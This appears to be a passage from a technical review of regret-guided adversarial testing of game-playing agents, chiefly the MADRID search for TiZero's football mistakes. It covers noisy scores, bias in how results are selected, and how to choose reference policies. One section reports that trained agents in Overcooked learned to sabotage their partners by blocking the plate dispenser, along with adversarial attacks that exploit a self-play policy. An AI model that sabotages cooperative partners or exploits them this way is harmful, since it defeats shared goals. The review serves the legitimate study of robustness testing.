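| 4 | 10.5% | 89% | 0.55 |
| 8 | 2.0% | 33% | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.28 |

Testing each scenario 16 times instead of four almost eliminates scores of 0.5, but it only halves the average highest score and takes four times as many games. The games needed to test 20 scenarios four times would be enough to test only five scenarios 16 times. The highest of those five scores would average 0.18, but a search that tries a quarter as many scenarios may miss real weaknesses.

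Luck can also keep a real weakness out of the archive. With four repetitions, there is a 30% chance that at least one of the 20 harmless scenarios scores 0.75 or more. Suppose one has scored exactly 0.75, and the search then tries a scenario where the reference scores in 75% of games and the target in 25%. The true regret against this reference is 0.5, but the new scenario must score 1 to beat the harmless one and enter the archive. This requires the reference to score in all four games and the target in none, which happens with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%.

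Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard formula for how much the best-scoring candidate's score overstates its true quality. If scores and errors are normally distributed and the errors are independent,

average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. The factor κ is the average highest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.87 for 20. In the illustration, h² is 0 and σ is 0.31, so the formula gives 0.57, close to the exact 0.55. If real differences contributed as much variance as the noise, h² would be 0.5, and half of the winner's lead over the average scenario would still be luck.

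Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small test set. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on unused items when the test set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. The gaps may be different for football scenarios, because each scenario gets new games, while the language models were tested on the same items for every comparison.

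### Testing stored examples again

The simplest remedy is to test every new example many times before admitting it. Flageat and Cully tried this on a simulated robot arm and on walking robots with two, four and six legs, holding the total number of tests per round fixed. On the four-legged and six-legged robots, repeated testing did no better than the ordinary search and filled fewer cells. They suggest that repeated testing discards unreliable early examples, such as a promising gait that often ends in a fall, before the search can improve them.

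Their alternative, Archive-sampling, lets such examples into the archive. Each round, it empties the archive, tests every example once more, updates the averages and puts the examples back. It also keeps runners-up in each cell, in case the top example's score was lucky. A new example with one lucky test can still displace one with a good average over 50 tests, so Parallel-Adaptive-sampling gives each new example as many tests as the median stored example has had.

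Parallel-Adaptive-sampling and Archive-sampling beat all the other methods on the four-legged robot, the hardest task. Parallel-Adaptive-sampling did slightly better of the two but took longer. On the other three tasks, the best method was Deep-Grid, which doesn't repeat tests. It keeps many examples in each cell and lets a new example replace any of them, even one with a higher score. An example that scored well by luck therefore doesn't stay for long, though a good one can be replaced too.

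Retesting the whole archive every round takes a lot of computation. Flageat, Huber and colleagues couldn't run Archive-sampling on two of their tasks because retesting the archive needed more than the 1,024 tests allowed per round. Their method, Extract-ME, spends only a quarter of each round's tests on stored examples, favouring those near the top of their cells. It removes the chosen examples from the archive, adds the new results to their records and considers them for a place again. Extract-ME at least matched the best earlier method on every task and beat all the earlier methods on the four-legged robot.

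Retesting doesn't have to increase the total number of tests. In a second experiment, Flageat and colleagues took an existing method that tested 128 new examples per round and replaced 32 of them with stored examples. The modified method produced better archives on all three walking tasks. MADRID could also use some of its games to replay stored scenarios. Its problem would be easier than that of the robot searches, where noise can also put an example in the wrong cell, because MADRID sorts scenarios by the ball's starting position, which noise doesn't affect.

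Other work searches for examples that behave consistently. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARIA, which takes a finished archive and repeatedly adjusts each example so that it lands in its cell more reliably and scores well there. ARIA then works outwards to fill the empty cells. The table gives total scores on retesting, which depend on both the quality of the examples and how many cells they fill.

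| Method | Robot arm | Four-legged robot | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 506 | 118 | 67 |
| 32 tests per new example | 534 | 307 | 169 |
| ARIA, starting from an ordinary archive | 722 | 766 | 81 |

ARIA did far better on the first two tasks, but on the two-legged robot it needed a better starting point, and it reached 248 when it started from a single well-trained controller. ARIA used up to 430 million evaluations per run, and the baselines had the same budget. A run took 20 minutes for the arm and 18.5 hours for the two-legged robot. Running that many football matches would be impractical. ARIA also mainly solves the problem of examples landing in the wrong cell, a problem MADRID doesn't have.

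Consistency can also conflict with a high average. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) compares a robot that reliably walks at 90% of top speed with a faster one that is more likely to fall. Which is better depends on the user. In football, suppose the reference's result is better than TiZero's by 1 in every repetition of one scenario, while in another it is better by 2 in 60% of repetitions and equal in the rest. The second scenario has the higher average, at 1.2, but a developer checking whether a fix worked may prefer the first because the mistake happens every time.

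### Selecting on one set of runs and scoring on another

Retesting during a search improves the archive, but the final scores may still be too high because they helped decide what the search kept. Flageat and Cully therefore judge a search by its corrected archive. They test each stored example 512 more times, discard the old scores and place the examples in an empty archive according to their median results. They chose 512 because the error had levelled off by that point when they tried up to 16,384 repetitions. These tests don't count towards the search's budget.

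The share of an archive's total score that disappears on retesting shows how much noise inflated the scores of the examples the search kept. In *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022) measured this loss by retesting each example 50 times. On all four walking tasks, ordinary MAP-Elites lost a larger share than a version that tested each new candidate ten times.

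Rutherford and colleagues use the same principle to measure how navigation policies perform on their worst maps. They sample 10,000 solvable maps and run the policy ten times on each. They select the maps with the lowest success rates, for example the worst 1%. Then they run the policy on those maps again and report only the new success rate.

Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time on every map. By chance alone, its measured success rate on the 100 maps where it scored lowest would be only about 58%. In new runs on those maps, its success rate would return to about 90%, showing that they are no harder than the rest.

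New runs give an unbiased result for the selected maps, but luck influenced the selection, so the policy's success rate on its true worst 1% of maps could be lower. Fresh scores also restore the lower bound on regret, because the average fresh score in a cell can't exceed the highest true regret there, provided that the reference is valid and nobody selects again on the new results. Dropping the scenarios that scored low in the retest and averaging the rest brings the bias back.

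Hu and Tang found that 64 unused test items were enough to remove the average bias in their loops' reported gains, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also tried a similar check inside the loop, choosing a rewrite on half of the items and accepting it only if it also did better on the other half. The final results were no better than when they accepted every apparent improvement. One possible reason is that splitting the items makes each comparison noisier, whereas Extract-ME combines old and new results.

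### Which football results could be inflated?

Neither the main text nor the appendix of Samvelyan and colleagues' paper describes a fresh evaluation of the final archive, so any figure that comes from the games used for selection could be too high. This applies to the archive's average regret, the averages for individual references and the regret maps of the pitch. It probably also applies to the 70% scoring rate and the finding that a weaker reference did better in about 90% of scenarios.

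Luck alone can produce figures like these. In the illustration, after 20 scenarios per cell, the reference appears to do better than the target in more than 99.9% of cells and to score in 61% of its games in the stored scenarios, although its true scoring rate is 25%. We can't tell from the illustration how much of the football result is luck, because nobody has reported how often the teams would score on a retest. But the 90% and 70% figures are weak evidence unless they come from new games.

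A rising regret curve is weak evidence too. A stored score can go up but never down, so the archive's average rises even when there is nothing to find. In the illustration, the average reaches 0.55 after 20 scenarios per cell and 0.74 after 100. The error bars don't reveal this upward bias because they come from three runs of each search, and all three runs share it.

Noise could also affect where the weaknesses appear to be. Samvelyan and colleagues found higher regret when the ball was near the opponent's goal. TiZero may really play worse there, but results are also noisier where goals are more common, so noise alone could make regret look highest near the goal. If both policies scored in only 5% of games, the chance that at least one of 20 scenarios reached 0.5 would fall from 89% to 21%.

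The highest reported regret, 1.75, is especially likely to be an overestimate because it is the largest of many noisy scores. Suppose the reference policy scores in half of its games in a scenario, TiZero concedes in half of its self-play games, and all the other games are goalless. The true regret is then 1. A single test with four repetitions gives an estimate of 1.75 or more only 3.5% of the time, but across 20 such scenarios, the chance of at least one estimate that high is 51%. The stored scenario could expose a serious mistake and still have a true regret well below 1.75.

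The comparison between MADRID and its baselines is harder to judge. MADRID's average is inflated because its archive keeps the luckiest scores, and the baseline without an archive doesn't have this problem. The other baseline fills an archive with random scenarios, so its average is inflated too, though not necessarily by the same amount. Flageat and Cully made a similar comparison on their robots and found that mutation usually inflated scores more than random sampling did. They explain that mutation produces many similar examples, and each gets another chance to be lucky. On the two-legged robot, random sampling had the better archive after correction. MADRID's lead over the random baseline might therefore shrink on a retest, or it might be real.

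Checking the archive's average would take little compute compared with the search. One run of MADRID fills up to 160 cells for one reference, so repeating the original four-repetition test once per cell would take up to 640 repetitions. The search used at least 20,000, even if it tried only one scenario in each of its 5,000 iterations. If the repeated tests used new games, the average would have a standard error of at most about 0.06. Checking individual scenarios would take many more repetitions.

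### What the videos add

Samvelyan and colleagues also inspected the highest-scoring scenarios and published videos of TiZero's mistakes. In one, a player shoots into its own goal without pressure. In others, TiZero passes to a teammate who is clearly offside, or a player runs back and forth with the ball without getting anywhere. Even if the scores are inflated, the videos show that TiZero can make these mistakes, because that doesn't depend on how often they happen.

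A video of one game can't show the average regret, though. The own goal might happen every time or once in 50 games, and we would have to replay the scenario to find out which.

Some videos are also less conclusive than others. An offside pass is a mistake whatever happens next, but a shot that the goalkeeper saves may have been a reasonable choice. Samvelyan and colleagues show TiZero shooting from a narrow angle and missing, while the reference policy starts from the same position, moves to a better one and scores. The reference policy could have scored by luck, so testing the claim that TiZero chose badly takes repeated games as well. A habit such as TiZero's constant sprinting is easier to confirm, because it should be visible in any of its matches.

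## Which weaknesses does a regret-guided search favour, and which does it miss?

A regret-guided search would still favour some weaknesses over others even if a tester repeated every scenario thousands of times to remove the effect of luck on the scores. Which weaknesses it favours also depends on the reference policies, what counts as success, what the target can see, and whether the search trains its own partner or opponent. Researchers have measured some of these effects. Others follow from the design of the searches, and nobody has measured their size.

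### References that share the target's habits

In the football search, Samvelyan and colleagues found that estimated regret rose with the rank of the earlier TiZero version used as the reference, and that the simulator's built-in bots gave about the same regret as versions from the middle of training. They conclude that later versions reveal more severe vulnerabilities. Another possibility is that the vulnerabilities were equally severe and the better references took more advantage of them. The average regrets can't distinguish these explanations because the search collected different positions for each reference. Replaying a weak reference's positions with a strong one would help, since a large rise in regret would show that those positions were worse than they had seemed.

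The search can also miss a weakness entirely. If all 51 references do as badly as TiZero in some position, its estimated regret is 0, however serious the mistake. No one has counted such cases, but they are likely, because 48 of the references come from TiZero's own training run. Similarly, a search that used earlier versions of KataGo as references could have missed KataGo's ring weakness, because those versions probably couldn't exploit it.

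The three bots, which don't come from that training run, exposed some mistakes particularly clearly. In the positions found with them, TiZero's most common mistake was hesitating before shooting. TiZero was also reluctant to pass to better-placed teammates, which the bots did consistently. Although the bots are weaker than TiZero overall, a few references from different sources may reveal more than many from a single training run.

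MADRID's archive gives each reference policy its own layer, which protects positions where only a bot does well. If all the references shared the same 160 cells, the late TiZero versions would probably displace many of these positions. The layers also record which policy to watch for a better way to play. But they can't make the references more varied, so 48 related policies may all expose the same mistake.

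A developer could train a responder to beat the frozen TiZero from random positions, then add it to the search as a reference with its own layer, the 52nd. Searching that layer would take about 8.5 GPU-days per run, but training the responder would probably take far more. The extra training for the attack on a defended KataGo took nearly as many GPU-days as the entire football search. A football responder would also have to play well from any starting position, whereas the Go attacker could steer every game towards the one weakness it had learned to exploit.

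### Scores earned against different opponents

Two accurate scores may not be comparable if they come from games against different opponents. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Pong and two chasing games. The algorithm searches for varied strategies for one side against 50 fixed opponents. It then picks 50 of those strategies as the fixed opponents for the other side's search, and continues alternating between sides for ten generations.

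The original algorithm groups strategies by what their games look like and picks the highest scorer in each group. This can favour strategies that happened to face easy opponents. In Anne and colleagues' best alternative, all 1,000 candidates play the same 50 opponents. For each candidate, the algorithm ranks the opponents by the candidate's score against them. It then groups candidates with similar rankings and picks the one with the highest average score in each group.

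The table gives median results over 20 runs of a game in which a fast cat that turns slowly chases a slower but more agile mouse. Every method had a total budget of 1.5 million games, and the tournaments used a third of theirs.

| How the algorithm picked opponents | Best cat's win rate | Best mouse's win rate | Best cat's score against the hardest mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament rankings | 56.7% | 87.4% | 0.81 |
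| Appearance of the games | 42.0% | 85.2% | 0.47 |
| At random | 39.5% | 85.3% | 0.48 |

For the last column, Anne and colleagues matched each mouse with the best available cat and reported the lowest of the cats' scores. A score above 0.5 means the cat catches the mouse. By this measure, runs with tournaments typically produced a cat that could catch each mouse, while the other runs left at least one mouse that none of their cats could catch. Picking by appearance was no better than picking at random. For one side in Pong, however, the tournament method's strategies were the least varied.

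MADRID's scores are comparable only within a layer, where the reference and the opponent stay the same. Anyone who picks the highest scores overall will therefore tend to pick positions found with the strongest references. A tournament that replays each stored position with the other 50 references could correct this. At four games per pairing of position and reference, it would take up to 1.6 million games, compared with at least 2 million for one search of all the layers. Replaying the positions with just five references of different kinds would still show whether almost any policy handles a position better than TiZero, which suggests an elementary mistake, or whether only one does.

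The weaknesses a search finds depend on the opponent as well as the reference. In both laser tag and car racing, Samvelyan estimated a trained policy's regret in 16 random environments against each of a set of opponents. The environment and the opponent with the highest average regret did not form the pair with the highest regret. These value-based estimates have the errors described earlier, but they suggest that a search with one fixed opponent, such as MADRID, which uses only TiZero, can miss serious weaknesses.

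### Quick failures near goal

A position counts in MADRID only if a team scores within 128 steps, about 4% of a match. Noise may explain part of the higher regret that Samvelyan and colleagues found near the opponent's goal, and this payoff rule probably explains some of the rest. One bad decision near the goal can change the result at once, but a mistake in midfield has to lead to an attack and then a goal within the 128 steps.

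Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-scoring scenarios and described 11 kinds of mistake.

| What TiZero does | What the reference does |
|---|---|
| Passes to a teammate who is offside | Runs at the goal and scores |
| Shoots into its own goal | Counter-attacks |
| Blocks a slow dribbler instead of tackling | Dribbles slowly past the defenders |
| Shoots from a narrow angle | Moves to a better position first |
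| Keeps the ball when a teammate is better placed | Passes |
| Shoots while sprinting | Slows down before shooting |
| Runs back and forth with the ball | Attacks the goal |
| Takes a poor line when defending | Closes down the striker |
| Sends the team back, leaving one attacker alone | Moves the attacker to a better position |
| Hesitates before shooting | Shoots at once |
| Ignores a loose ball near the goalkeeper | Reaches it first and scores |

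Eight of the 11 weaknesses are wasted attacks, and none is an error whose harm builds up over several minutes. TiZero may make such errors too, but this search was unlikely to find them. Even an offside pass, which always gives the ball away, has zero regret if neither side would have scored before time ran out.

A regret-guided search can miss small errors that recur throughout a match. Suppose TiZero's defenders stand slightly too far apart, which raises its chance of conceding by 2 percentage points in every 128 steps. The regret is only 0.02, so almost any missed chance would displace this error from the archive, even if each regret estimate used unlimited repetitions. But a match contains more than 23 such periods, so the error adds almost half a goal conceded per match. A missed chance with a regret of 0.5 that arises once in ten matches reduces TiZero's goal difference by an average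 of only 0.05 per match. If the poor spacing leads to goals only after step 128, its measured regret is 0.

Longer scenarios would catch more of these errors, but playing a full match could take 23 times as many steps. A tester could instead reward possession or good scoring chances. The search would then favour whatever earns that reward, and keeping the ball doesn't always help a team win.

The starting positions also limit what the search can find. Because MADRID starts from random placements, some of its positions may never arise in a real match. Every scenario takes place at the start of a match, so the search misses mistakes that TiZero makes only when its players are tired or it is protecting a lead. TiZero's network has a memory of earlier play, which presumably starts empty, so some of its mistakes may come from starting in the middle of an attack without that memory.

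Sorting the archive by ball position guarantees varied ball positions but not varied mistakes. An offside pass and a missed pass from the same place compete for one cell, while the same kind of own goal can fill several neighbouring cells. Zhao and colleagues sort their robot tests by the policy's embedding, a numerical representation produced by its network, rather than by object position. They also score tests by failure rate, which avoids bias from a set of reference policies.

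### When the target can't know the right answer

Regret compares the target with the best policy for one particular scenario. That policy may do well only because it relies on a fact the target cannot know. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the player. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching it earns 1, and choosing the wrong arm earns −1.

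Beukman and colleagues describe two T-shaped mazes that a player can't tell apart. The best policy for each maze gets a reward of 1, but the player can only guess, which gets 0 on average. The regret is then 1 in both mazes, and lowering it in one raises it in the other. They call this irreducible regret. In their ordinary mazes the reward is at most 0.9, so a search for the highest regret would choose the T-shaped mazes even if the player failed every ordinary one.

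They tested this in training, using exact regret so that estimation errors couldn't be to blame. In one game, a policy has to pull the correct lever out of 64. The right lever earns 1 and a wrong one −1, but when the answer is hidden, both payoffs are ten times larger. The expected return from guessing is then

10 × (1/64 − 63/64) ≈ −9.7,

and the regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, the regret can't exceed 2. PLR, the replay method described earlier, therefore trained almost entirely on hidden answers. The resulting policy failed even when the answer was visible.

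Beukman and colleagues' method, ReMiDi, first trains on the scenarios with the highest regret, then looks for new ones that the policy can tell apart from those. With ReMiDi, the policy always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible and did no worse when the answer was hidden. The method also helped simulated robots learn to walk when some of their training tasks required guessing an action. A four-legged robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with PLR.

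Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce irreducible regret, which they say has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They add that imperfect regret estimates make the problem less severe. A more accurate estimate could therefore make a search more likely to get stuck on cases where the policy can only guess.

When the target is already trained, the search may fill its archive with mistakes that no player could have avoided. In the three-card poker example, a player with the king is right to fold to a bet. But in a deal where the opponent holds the queen, calling would have won 2 and folding loses 1, so the regret of folding is 3. A search over individual deals would report this correct fold as a serious mistake. To avoid this, a tester can group the deals that the player can't tell apart and compare the target with the best single policy for the whole group.

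Using a fixed reference with the same information as the target doesn't solve the problem. In the T-shaped mazes, a reference that always turns left earns 1 when the goal is on the left. If the target guesses, its estimated regret is 1 in that maze and −1 in the other. The archive keeps the first result and discards the second, so the reference looks more skilled than the target even though it always turns left. The effect is probably smaller in football, because each player's observations include the ball and both teams, but nobody has measured it.

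### Partners that play badly on purpose

Some searches also train a new policy to play with or against the target. An opponent in a zero-sum game helps itself by hurting the target, but players in a cooperative game share the payoff, so a partner rewarded for the target's failure may learn to make both players fail. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

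Regret removes only the simplest form of it. If a partner refuses to cooperate with anyone, even the best policy does badly and the regret is low. But a partner can also cooperate with the comparison policy and sabotage the target. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, define cooperative regret as

V(partner, best response to partner) − V(partner, target).

Training the partner to maximise this difference can raise the first term or lower the second. For example, the partner could work well in situations that only its best response reaches and stop helping everywhere else.

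Lauffer and colleagues found sabotage in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together. Two existing methods train policies to score well with their own teammates but badly with one another's. In a small kitchen, the policies scored 240 and 220 with their own teammates but only 1.25 and 2 when mixed. The policies were standing in front of the plate dispenser to stop their partners from finishing a dish, although their scores made it look as if they had learned incompatible ways of cooking. When Lauffer and colleagues changed the first method to prevent sabotage, the policies scored 240 both with their own teammates and when mixed, so there was little real incompatibility to find in this kitchen.

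Rational policy gradient (RPG) is designed to make the adversary's policy a best response to at least one possible partner. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The second player can also quit, in which case both lose 1. An adversary that only wants to hurt the first player will quit whatever the first player does. Quitting is never a best response, so RPG's requirement excludes it. The adversary can still choose right against a player who always chooses left, which exposes a weakness the player can fix by choosing each side half the time. The player then earns 0.5 on average against any adversary that doesn't quit.

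To apply this rule, RPG trains the adversary to maximise its reward when playing with a helper policy, called a manipulator. The manipulator learns to teach the adversary habits that work badly with the target. It is not needed after training.

Lauffer and colleagues tested several attacks on fixed policies in a game where two players collect coins and earn 1 if they meet with coins of the same colour. The table shows the targets' average scores. The attacks in the last two columns both use RPG, but one tries to lower the target's score and the other tries to raise its regret.

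| How the target was trained | Score in training | Ordinary attack | RPG attack on score | RPG attack on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| RPG, for diverse policies | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| RPG, against a score-lowering adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| RPG, against a regret-raising adversary | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The ordinary attack reduced every target's score to 0 by collecting no coins, so it did not show which was more robust. The regret attack revealed large differences between them. The RPG attack on score missed the weakness in the self-play policy, so surviving one such attack is poor evidence of robustness. In Overcooked, however, the same attack reduced a self-play policy's score from 240 to 4.6. The policy relied on the two cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the adversary moved the other way.

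RPG slows training. The version that looks for diverse policies took about three times as long as the method it modifies. RPG also needs large batches of games, and Lauffer and colleagues can't guarantee that the policies it produces are rational. The rule also excludes malicious and faulty partners, which a real system might meet.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues instead reward the partner for being useful to its own best response. They add λ times that pair's return to the regret. If R_max is the highest return any partner can achieve with its best response, and R_min is the lowest return any partner can cause when playing with the target, the partner's return with its best response is at least

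(λ × R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1).

With R_max = 100, R_min = 0 and λ = 3, this guarantees a return of at least 75. The guarantee covers only games played from the usual start, so the partner could still sabotage the target in situations that arise only when they play together. ROTATE therefore applies the same objective from every situation encountered during training.

MADRID avoids sabotage because its references are fixed before the search begins. The search changes only the positions, and no policy learns to make TiZero fail. A reference that plays badly lowers the estimated regret. A trained responder would also avoid the problem, because the two football teams have opposing goals. In a cooperative game, however, a newly trained partner would need safeguards against sabotage.

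### Ranking a rare flaw and a common one

In an invented board game, a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The target has two flaws. One is a trap that arises in only 0.1% of its ordinary games but almost always makes it lose. The other is a small endgame mistake that matters in half of its games. In both situations, the target averages 0 against a copy of itself.

An opponent that knows about the flaws must choose one of two plans at the start of each game. It can try to set up the trap, which succeeds in 80% of games and loses nothing if it fails, or it can play for the endgame, which it can reach every time.

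| Measure | Trap | Endgame mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Regret when the situation arises | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Share of ordinary games | 0.1% | 50% |
| Regret weighted by frequency | 0.0009 | 0.02 |
| Opponent's average winnings from aiming for it | 0.72 | 0.04 |

The trap has the highest regret, but the endgame mistake ranks first when regret is weighted by frequency. If these are the target's only flaws, its exploitability is 0.72, and nearly all of that comes from the trap. The frequency-weighted ranking is the most useful when opponents are ordinary players who don't know about either flaw. That can change quickly once someone publishes the trap, because its frequency in past games no longer predicts how often it will arise.

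If chance alone decided which situations arose, an opponent couldn't steer towards the trap. A best responder would then gain 0.0009 per game from the trap and 0.02 from the endgame mistake, so exploitability would rank the two weaknesses in the same order as frequency-weighted regret does.

These rankings use the true values, and estimates could reverse them. If none of the reference policies can exploit the trap, its estimated regret is 0 and the endgame mistake ranks first. A responder trained against the target would probably learn to exploit the endgame mistake first, because it would encounter that mistake far more often than the trap. If its training stopped there, the estimated exploitability would be 0.04, one-eighteenth of the true value.
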